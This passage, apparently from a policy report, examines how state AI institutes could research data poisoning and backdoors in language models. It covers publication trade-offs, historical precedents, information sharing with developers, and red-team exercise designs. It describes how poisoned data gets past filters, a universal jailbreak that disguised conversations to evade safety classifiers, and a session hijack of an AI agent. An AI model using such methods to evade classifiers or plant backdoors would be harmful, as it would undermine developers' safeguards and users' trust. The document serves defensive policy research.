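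Private sharing does best because the example assumes that it leads to a defence fairly soon and adds little risk. If developers took five years instead of two to produce the defence, the expected number would be 0.30, the same as for withholding.

A deadline for publication would limit the damage if private work failed to produce a defence. If the developers found no defence for six years, the expected number of attacks would be 0.36. If the institute published after one year and outsiders found a defence a year later, the expected number would be 0.26, with 0.06 from the year before publication and 0.20 from the year after.

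The yearly chance of an attack under secrecy matters just as much. If others were likely to discover the attack independently, that chance might be 10% rather than 5%. Withholding would then lead to 0.60 expected attacks, and publishing would be better if a defence arrived within three years.

Nobody knows any of these inputs well. Successful poisoning may go unnoticed, so the few known cases, such as Pliny the Liberator's, are weak evidence of how often attacks happen. The wait for a defence could be short or very long. Microsoft described its scanner for simple backdoors about four months after the 250-document study came out, though the study may not have prompted it. TrojAI's teams worked for more than four years without finding a sure way to remove a backdoor.

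The formula also treats every attack as equally harmful and leaves out attacks on developers who never adopt the defence. Its main use is to show an institute what to find out before publishing. The wait for a defence is probably the easiest input to learn about, because the institute can ask its staff to spend a few months looking for one.

### Bird flu and cryptography

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. In December, a biosecurity board that advises the US government recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would receive them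 separately.

Nobody found a practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. Somebody would have had to decide who those people were, and export laws made it harder to send the details abroad. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The American board saw revised papers in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both in full that year.

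An AI institute would find it easier to decide whom to tell, at least at the frontier, because only a few companies train the largest models. It would have more trouble listing everyone who trains or modifies open-weight models. It can also agree on rules for publication before it starts its research, whereas the biologists had finished their experiments before the board considered publication.

American cryptographers tried voluntary review. In the late 1970s, the NSA worried that academic papers would help foreign governments protect their messages or break American codes. A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed in 1981 that researchers send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Some researchers took part, and the agency seems to have objected to few papers.

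A paper stays secret only if everyone who has a copy keeps it secret. In 1989, Xerox decided not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected to it. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it online.

Voluntary review was a light burden, but it probably kept little information secret. The NSA also had a conflict of interest as the reviewer, because it benefited when foreign governments used weak codes. University researchers might be more willing to show a poisoning paper to AISI if AISI promised not to pass it to GCHQ.

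### The American halt of 2026

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The order had set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability a week earlier. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

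The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause and said many agencies were contributing to the president's plans for AI.

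Concern about misuse is a reason to withhold details of how a model could help an attacker. It is a weaker reason to stop publishing reviews altogether, because a reviewer can report how capable a model is without explaining how to misuse it.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help companies and independent testers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He mentioned data poisoning by foreign states as one of the dangers. He also supported the NSA's role, so he wanted CAISI to publish alongside the classified programme.

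Other critics were more worried about the classified programme itself. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that CISA, one of the agencies in charge, had lost a third of its staff. It called on Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is accountable. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard for the most dangerous models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

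The administration also kept its voluntary testing framework secret. It finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

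Meanwhile, CAISI kept publishing other work. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported halt. It published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July, a week after that model's release, and work on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, later in the year.

It also published guidance. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA released practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The last practice is to share information publicly. In November, the centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do. Its parent agency also released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and possible defences, announced in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). The catalogue sorts attacks partly by the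 stage of a model's life at which they happen. The American government was evidently still willing to publish general information about attacks.

ABC News's report on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. But NIST's list of publications shows no new review of an American model since June. It doesn't seem to show one from the previous year either, although one entry concerns work with leading American developers. Outsiders can't tell from the list which reports, if any, the instruction stopped.

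The Kimi K3 assessment includes American models but doesn't name them. UK AISI and CAISI found that in a simulated attack on a company network, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Readers can see how far ahead the American models were, but a bank choosing between two of them can't tell from it which is more dangerous.

The halt was therefore partial and applied at most to American models. The *Journal* described it as a pause, but it still appears to be in force for those models. The administration finalised its framework in August, and nobody has publicly said that the centre may resume reviewing American models in public.

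The instruction concerned reviews of finished models, but officials could give a similar one about attacks on training. British ministers could do the same, because AISI is part of a government department. Working with outsiders gives an institute some protection against this. To suppress the 250-document study, a minister would have had to persuade Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute as well.

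### What classification costs

Classification would limit who could do the work. The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and applicants can wait months. Many of the country's best AI researchers are foreign. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 and found that about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. An institute that classified its attack research would have to do without most of these foreign researchers or keep them on other projects.

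Restrictions on foreigners can also come with little warning. The Brennan Center reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was an export control, not classification, but it would affect a research team with foreign members in a similar way. The restriction seems not to have lasted for AISI, which was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

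Secrecy would also hurt allied institutes. Britain and the United States have shared secrets for decades, so AISI could probably still receive a classified American finding, though perhaps only a few of its staff could read it. But other members of their international network of AI institutes, such as Kenya and Singapore, have no comparable arrangement. Developers in those countries may use the same public datasets and open-weight models, so their models may have the same weaknesses.

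Secrecy would also make mistakes last longer. Anyone who reads the 250-document study can correct the document length in Banerjee and Aarne's estimate, but if the study had been secret, developers might have gone on using the wrong figure. As a partial remedy for the NSA's tests, the Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the standards. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. An institute could also use them to check classified attack research. But the government funds them, so they would be better placed to catch a technical error than to resist political pressure.

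Some findings should be kept secret despite these drawbacks. If an intelligence agency learns from a spy that a foreign state is poisoning a particular dataset, publishing the details could expose the spy. The institute could still tell developers to stop using the dataset without saying how it knew. The institute should also keep secret any tested collection of poisoned documents that gets past every known filter, whether or not it formally classifies the collection.

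Most results about how models learn from poisoned data don't need this treatment. An institute could publish them after giving developers some warning, and keep the weaknesses of a particular company's pipeline confidential by contract. The hardest case is a method that works on everyone's models and has no foreseeable defence. The calculation above gives some support for sharing such a method privately and setting a date to publish it or review the decision. The recipients would need to include the main developers of open-weight models, because they can't recall a poisoned model once it is released.

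## How would companies and the state share what they know?

An institute that wants to share a new attack privately has to reach the developers who can defend against it. It also needs information from them to learn whether an attack that works on its own models would work on theirs.

### What each side would ask for

An institute studying a company's model training would want to see at least four things, and the company would have a reason to refuse each.

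| What the institute would ask for | What it could learn | Why a company might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| How the company filters its data | Which kinds of poison get through | An attacker with the same information could write poison that passes |
| Checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training | When a planted behaviour appears, and whether later training removes it | Early copies have few safeguards, and a thief could finish training them |
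| Post-training data | Whether an insider could hide something in it | Competitors would like to copy it, and it may include users' conversations |
| Incident reports | Which attacks people actually attempt | The reports could embarrass the company or help someone who is suing it |

Outsiders rarely get checkpoints of commercial models. The 250-document study could use a half-trained version of Pythia because Pythia's makers had published it. The state could also learn from incident reports how often people try to poison training data, which nobody outside the companies knows.

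In return, a company would want to hear about new attacks before they become public, and about the people likely to use them. Banerjee and Aarne list what government agencies could offer: profiles of attackers, evidence linking an attack to a particular state, unpublished flaws in the software that developers rely on, and alerts about operations under way. An institute like CAISSI has little of this information. It can mainly tell a company about new attacks and how it compares with other developers, which may not be enough to persuade the company to reveal its filters.

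The institute has reasons to hold back information too. One is the risk of leaks. Another is that a developer given every attack can adjust its filter to catch those attacks and pass the next test without being much safer. The institute would need to keep some attacks for later tests, as TrojAI's test team did with its models.

Some experiments need much less sharing. For example, an institute could send a company 10,000 poisoned documents mixed with ordinary ones. The company would run them through its filter on its own machines and report which got through. If 30 poisoned documents pass, the filter catches 99.7% of that kind of poison, and an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant about 83,000. The institute would learn this without seeing the filter. But it would have to trust the company's report or send someone to watch, and it couldn't reuse the documents,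 because the company would have seen them.

People can also share knowledge that a company would be reluctant to write down. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that company researchers spend 6 to 12 months on government research programmes while keeping their ties to their employers. A researcher who has built a data filter would know which questions are worth asking. But they would also return to their employer knowing about the government's unreleased attacks, and the employer's competitors might resent that.

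### What the present agreements cover

The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks and safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes its work with the same two companies as voluntary. It has also examined with the NCSC how well the software industry's methods of reporting flaws would work for flaws in AI models' safeguards.

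AISI's memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the company announced in December 2025, is worded more broadly. In it, the company promises access to its models, data and ideas. The research topics listed are monitoring a model's written reasoning, how models affect users' wellbeing, and how AI affects the economy. "Data" could include training data, but none of these topics requires AISI to study how someone might tamper with it.

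The White House says that when developers give the American government early access to models under Executive Order 14409, the access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government may use the model. A company that agreed to show an institute its training would want all of these terms, probably in a stricter form.

Agencies also need to share with one another. The American institute chairs a national security taskforce, TRAINS, which began with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes joint risk assessments and red-team exercises, and reports more than ten member agencies by May 2026. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part from the start, and they have computers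 and secure buildings that CAISSI lacks. Companies are not members, so the taskforce can share findings between agencies but does not itself connect them to developers.

Developers share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, which then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement could cover a poisoning attack. Banerjee and Aarne object that governments take no part and that the agreement lacks the legal protection companies need before they share commercially sensitive details. Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works, because the information the companies exchange is confidential.

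The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most extensive written arrangement for sharing this information. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to protect their models against insiders, including by checking training data for signs of tampering. They also agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. Theft of a model's weights would plainly count as such a breach. It is less clear whether a company would have to report a few hundred poisoned web pages that it found in its data before they did any harm. Meta declined to sign the code. Companies that did sign may be more careful about what they write because their reports go to a regulator.

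None of these arrangements clearly gives a state institute access to a company's filters, checkpoints or post-training data.

### Does sharing lead to repairs?

Sharing between companies and the state has worked for safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes security improvements at both companies to tests that CAISI ran with AISI.

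Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it let the institutes test several versions of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that worked on many kinds of harmful request. It disguised conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address that whole class of attack, not just the one example. This seems to be the clearest published case of a state institute finding a flaw in time for a company to fix it before release, although Anthropic doesn't date each change.

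OpenAI's case is better documented but came later, when the product was already on sale. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

These cases show that companies will act on an institute's findings when the repair is quick. If a company learned a week before release that its model had a backdoor from pre-training, it might have to retrain the model, so it would have more reason to dispute the finding.

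### The proposed sharing centres

American industries such as banking and health have information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies warn one another about attacks. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

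There is no public sign that the centre has opened. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that talks with industry were continuing and that he didn't know when they would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA would be an obvious choice for the work, but Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that the agency was absent from public discussion of the task force.

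Some people in the existing network doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, makes this case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Existing centres have members, staff and rules for confidential material, so they could start sooner. However, their experience is mostly with ordinary hacking, and an analyst who can recognise malicious software may not know what to do with a sample of poisoned text.

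Banerjee and Aarne want a new centre for sharing information, but they disagree with the administration about who should belong to it. The administration's version is meant for critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne would add the companies that build AI. Their list has five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four cloud providers, and the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They want members to share information about attacks on training as well as ordinary break-ins.

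Oddly, that list omits CAISI, although the administration's plan gives it a role. A centre whose government members were all security agencies could warn companies about spies, but it would have fewer people able to reproduce an attack on training. The companies on the list are all American, so foreign developers who collect the same web pages would have to learn about an attack some other way.

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for closer sharing, citing a cyberattack that AI ran while people only supervised. Anthropic discovered the attack through its own monitoring. Attacks on training would probably also be discovered by the developer, since only the developer sees the data and the training run.

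The administration has set up its other channel, a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury and other agencies to form it with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. It was to co-ordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and help distribute patches. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 2 July. The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July.

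When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not explained which agency would run it from day to day or how sensitive data would be protected, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle mainly co-ordinates work on vulnerabilities and doesn't direct companies to fix them. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

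Gold Eagle would be of limited use for attacks on training. The clearinghouse could handle a bug in the code of a widely used data filter as it would any other software flaw, but it has no obvious way to deal with a style of poisoned text that many filters miss.

### Legal protection that keeps expiring

American companies that share information about cyberattacks have had some legal protection since Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act shields them from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims, and exempts what they share from public records requests. It also limits how regulators can use that information against the company that supplied it.

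The protection has become unreliable. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that it lapsed for six weeks in October and November 2025, and for three days in early 2026. Congress has since passed only short extensions, and the latest expires on 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants any long extension to include limits on what he regards as CISA's past threats to free speech.

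It is unclear how much the lapses have mattered. In a November letter, 35 business groups argued that companies share quickly only when they are certain of the law. But Bureaucracy Times reports that Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing such information, said he had not seen much change. Even a law that doesn't lapse can't guarantee useful sharing. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of warnings passing through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped taking part.

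A permanent extension would still leave two gaps for attacks on training.

Congress wrote the act before generative AI. It protects information about cyber threats and security vulnerabilities, and lawyers could disagree about whether a set of odd web pages counts as either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in November that the act's age makes it difficult to report threats specific to AI. Experts also told the office that uncertainty over liability was an important reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

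A company that shares information with the government is generally shielded from lawsuits only if it reports through the Department of Homeland Security's system. A company that reported a weakness directly to CAISSI, in the Commerce Department, might not be protected. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that Homeland Security has also set up a new council for discussions with critical industries, but without the liability protections of its predecessor.

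Antitrust law is also a worry, because the leading developers are competitors. If they agreed to stop using a dataset, its supplier could accuse them of a boycott. Banerjee and Aarne want Homeland Security to create a safe harbour for sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning, and to state that this information is not competitively sensitive. The department probably can't do this alone, since it doesn't enforce antitrust law and can't stop private lawsuits. In a 2014 policy statement, the agencies that do enforce it reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. A similar statement on attacks against training would help, but only Congress could give full protection.

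### Why companies became warier in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 gave companies reason to worry about what the government does with information about their models.

The first began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

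The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer has this ability, and attack research on insider threats would document it in detail, including which employees can change the training data and how they could avoid detection. A company in a dispute with the government might not want such a study to exist, particularly in a government file.

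The second dispute concerns consumer protection. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A company's candid report to CAISSI about a failed data filter could become evidence that it had misled its customers about safety.

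Neither dispute began with something a company had told an institute, so there is only indirect evidence that such disputes discourage sharing. Companies also write internal reports about incidents whether or not they share them, and the FTC can demand those too. Anthropic and OpenAI were in close contact with the government about cryptographic weaknesses in the same months. They may be more willing to reveal flaws in other people's products than in their own.

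American aviation has dealt with a similar fear since 1976 by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. Pilots send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees them. The regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional mistake that a pilot has reported promptly. Removing a company's name would hide much less in AI, because there are only a handful of leading developers. A promise not to use the reports for enforcement would probably help more.

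AISI has an advantage here because it isn't a regulator and has no part in the Pentagon's contracts or the FTC's investigation. But the White House can interrupt its access to American companies, as it did that autumn.

### METR's redacted review

In November, METR, the non-profit that AISI chose to review its July incident, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

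Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers know that the published evidence is weaker than what METR saw.

METR seems to have stayed independent of the company despite the access. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider without internal data would have found it hard to make that criticism with authority.

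A state institute could study a company's training on similar terms. For example, it might report that a filter missed one in 20 kinds of poison, and the company would remove any description of the poison or the filter from the report. Customers would learn something useful without the report revealing much to attackers. Other developers might have the same weakness but would learn too little to fix it, so the institute would still need permission to brief them privately.

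But METR's review was about the pace of research, and a company may find it easier to admit that its research is going quickly than that someone could corrupt its product. Anthropic also decided what to redact. A company in its position could remove embarrassing evidence and cite commercial secrecy as the reason. An institute could guard against this by agreeing beforehand which kinds of detail the company may remove and keeping the right to publish its own conclusion.

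## How could such a programme be set up?

Besides agreeing how to redact the results, the institute and the company have to settle in advance who will attack, what they will attack and who can stop them. Banerjee and Aarne's plan for the United States covers some of these points. Governments also have experience of organising attacks for defensive purposes, on military networks in 1997 and on banks since 2014.

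### The plan for AI companies

To corrupt a model from inside a company's network, an attacker has to get in and then tamper with the training. Banerjee and Aarne would test these two steps separately. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, the computing clusters and the development systems. Private specialists would start with an agreed level of access and try to poison or sabotage a model. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies would run the programme.

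Splitting the work makes the teams easier to staff, but nobody would see a whole attack. Suppose the intelligence team reaches the data store in one attempt out of three, and the specialists' poisoned data gets past the filter half the time. Multiplying these rates gives a one-in-six chance that a whole attack succeeds. The true figure could be lower, because engineers who noticed the break-in would probably check the data.

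The specialists would attack replica pipelines and saved copies of models on isolated machines, because corrupting a live training run could waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. In the first rounds the attackers would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. The organisers would remove these advantages in later rounds to find out how strong the defences have to be to catch an attack. For example, the attackers might be able to read the filter's code and edit the dataset directly in the first round, but only publish web pages in the last. If the defenders start winning once the attackers can't read the filter's code, the company learns how much its defences depend on keeping that code secret.

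One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more could join in the second year. By the third year, the government could make the exercises mandatory for every frontier developer that has large federal contracts or counts as critical infrastructure. A requirement tied to contracts would cover the companies whose models the government uses, but it could miss a developer that the government had stopped buying from, a plausible case after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

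Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that the replicas in their own plan are realistic enough. They also don't know how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, because the poison has to survive every later stage. This second doubt matters a good deal because outsiders have their best chance of planting something during pre-training.

A company could partly get round this by training small models from scratch with its own filters and its own post-training. Three poisoned models and three clean ones would cost about $250,000 in computing, based on the earlier estimate of $42,000 for a model with 13 billion parameters. The results would show whether the poison survived the company's methods in a small model, but not what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

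The plan also doesn't say who would decide whether to disclose a weakness, or what would make the organisers halt an exercise.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Banerjee and Aarne want to repeat the success of Eligible Receiver, the NSA's 1997 exercise against American military networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) draws on declassified documents to describe how the NSA's team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers who wanted to force the United States to change its policies.

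The exercise lasted four days. According to Security Magazine, the attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities were simulated in a tabletop game, which provided the background for a real intrusion into the computers of US Pacific Command. The team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account SC Magazine reports. Many systems required no login or had very simple passwords. One of the team's leaders, Keith Abernethy, said afterwards that "we only played about 30% of what we could have".

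Officials also struggled to decide who should respond. A Marine general noted that it was hard to tell ordinary crime from a hostile attack, which made it hard to choose between the police and the military. An AI company that found its data had been poisoned would have a similar problem, because the culprit could be a prankster, an employee or a foreign state.

The Pentagon introduced alert levels for its networks and, in December 1998, set up a joint task force to defend them, the forerunner of US Cyber Command. The repairs were slow. Only months after the exercise, real intruders got into military computers, and slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff record that there was still no effective warning system and that legal questions remained open. The Department of Defense's briefing slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, include plans for further red-team attacks and for checks on whether the fixes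 worked. An AI programme would need those checks too, because a company can easily change a filter without stopping the attack.

Eligible Receiver is good evidence that an exercise can prompt a government to protect its own systems. It is weaker evidence about private companies, because the power-grid part was only a game. Secrecy also limited what others could learn from the exercise. More than 20 years later, Abernethy and the head of the red team were still campaigning to declassify the story for use as a case study.

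### Hired attackers in banking

The bank schemes are a closer precedent, because most of their targets are private companies. British regulators have run theirs, CBEST, since 2014. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, says it started another in 2016 and that the European Central Bank (ECB) based TIBER-EU, a common European method, on it two years later. The EU has since made such tests compulsory for its most important financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says these firms must have a test at least every three years, unless the authorities change the interval.

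The state organises and oversees these tests but doesn't carry out the attacks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes the British version. The regulator normally chooses the bank and proposes which of its services to test. The bank then forms a small control group to manage the test. Nobody else at the bank should know about the test, so that the security staff react as they would to a real attacker.

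Most of the intelligence comes from the private sector. The bank hires an accredited company, which spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the bank and how. Another accredited company then spends about 14 weeks turning these scenarios into attacks on the bank's live systems. British intelligence plays a small part through the NCSC, which issues free warnings, some of them based on sources that nobody else can offer. The regulator checks whether the bank has signed up for these warnings. An AI scheme would probably have to rely more on the state, because there is no comparable market for intelligence about people who poison training data.

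The EU's rules are similar. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires an outside intelligence provider for every test, and at least three attack scenarios over at least 12 weeks. One scenario may involve a threat that does not exist yet, which would suit AI because there are few known attacks to copy. Some financial firms may use their own staff as attackers if they bring in outsiders for at least every third test, but DORA requires the large banks that the ECB classes as significant to hire outside attackers every time.

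Bank testers start outside and, if they get stuck, can ask the control group for a "leg-up", such as a password or a description of the next system. Banerjee and Aarne's attackers would instead start with full access and gradually lose it. The banks' order is better for finding out how far a real attacker would get. Starting with full access finds deep weaknesses sooner, which helps if the attackers have only a few weeks.

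British testers may also go up to the point where they could do serious damage, and stop there. An intelligence team could do the same at an AI company by leaving a harmless marker in the real training data to show that it can edit them. This would test the live system without corrupting a model, and the specialists could use a replica to find out what an attacker might do next.

The attackers' report goes to the bank, and the Bank of England requires the bank to remove personal information and technical details, such as system names, before the regulator sees it. The regulators later publish an anonymised summary of recent tests. In the EU, the officials overseeing a test can also ask for a version without sensitive information. These rules should reduce the damage if someone steals the regulator's files. An AI institute could likewise leave a company's filter code with the company and keep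 only the result.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says nobody passes or fails a test, but a bank may still want to look good. In Britain, the companies hired for the test must therefore tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has warned its security staff, kept weak systems out of the test or pressed for a more favourable report. The bank must also report a company that manipulates the results.

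### What the bank tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) counted 469 successful tactics in 13 tests, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as software without the latest fixes, passwords stored in plain text, and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. Eligible Receiver's attackers had also found careless handling of passwords 28 years earlier.

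The count doesn't show how many tactics failed, how serious each success was, or how many of the weaknesses an earlier test had already found. A commentator quoted by Professional Security called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted banks to add continuous, partly automated testing of their own. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, praised the Dutch tests in its 2025 review of the Netherlands as instrumental in uncovering vulnerabilities, according to DNB (2025). The reviews give good evidence that hired attackers find weaknesses, but much less evidence that the tests have made successful attacks on banks rarer.

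The tests are also slow. CBEST takes 9 to 12 months on average. Under the EU's rules, a bank can take six months to define the scope. Gathering intelligence then takes about four weeks, and the attack takes at least 12. The defenders' report can take up to ten more weeks and the summary up to eight. A bank that used all this time would need about 14 months, plus the time officials take to approve each step. A leading AI developer might release several models in that time, so exercises on AI would have to be shorter or focus on parts of the pipeline that stay the same from one model to the next.

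Bank regulators can also require a test, which neither AISI nor CAISSI can do. The European Commission's rules oblige the attackers in a bank test to remove backdoors and other malicious software afterwards, but TrojAI's researchers found no sure way to remove a backdoor from a model. This is a strong reason to stay with replicas.

### Four designs compared

A state institute could take one of four broad approaches to attacks on training. The table compares them using cost estimates from earlier sections. The figure for an attack on a replica is illustrative and assumes six people working for a year at $250,000 each, plus the cost of the six small models described above.

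| Design | What it can teach | Cost | Leak risk | Independence | Company consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | How finished models behave, but not how often tests miss a planted flaw | Little beyond present budgets | Low for poison, since the institute makes none | High for open models, lower where companies control access | Needed for unreleased models |
| In-house research on small models | How attacks and detectors work in models of up to tens of billions of parameters | From under $100 to about $500,000 in computing per study, plus staff | Moderate, since the institute stores poisoned data and models | High | Not needed |
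| Consented attacks on company replicas | Whether poison passes one company's filters and survives its post-training | About $1.75 million per exercise | High, since the results describe real defences | Moderate, since the company can withdraw | Essential |
| Research funded elsewhere and checked by the institute | A wider range of attacks and defences | Grants, plus a few staff to check results | Moderate to high, since more people hold the material | Varies with who gets the grants | Not needed for work on open models |

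Evaluation alone is the cheapest option. It is enough if the main worry is what a model can do or how easily users can get past its safeguards, but it is a poor way to look for planted flaws.

In-house research is the easiest addition because an institute can start it without anyone's permission. Only attacks on a replica would show whether a particular company is protected, but they depend on goodwill, which was scarce in 2026. At the illustrative price, one exercise would cost more than a sixth of CAISSI's annual budget and about 2% of AISI's.

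Under the last design, the institute would pay university groups or security firms to do the experiments and check their work. Banerjee and Aarne want a new programme of this kind on detecting tampered models, in which some teams plant flaws and others look for them. They are particularly interested in techniques that give defenders the last move, such as further training that overrides a backdoor nobody has found. The institute could prepare some of the models itself and keep them back for the final test, as TrojAI's test team did. It could also repeat a sample of the experiments, since developers shouldn't redesign their filters around an attack that the institute's staff can't reproduce.

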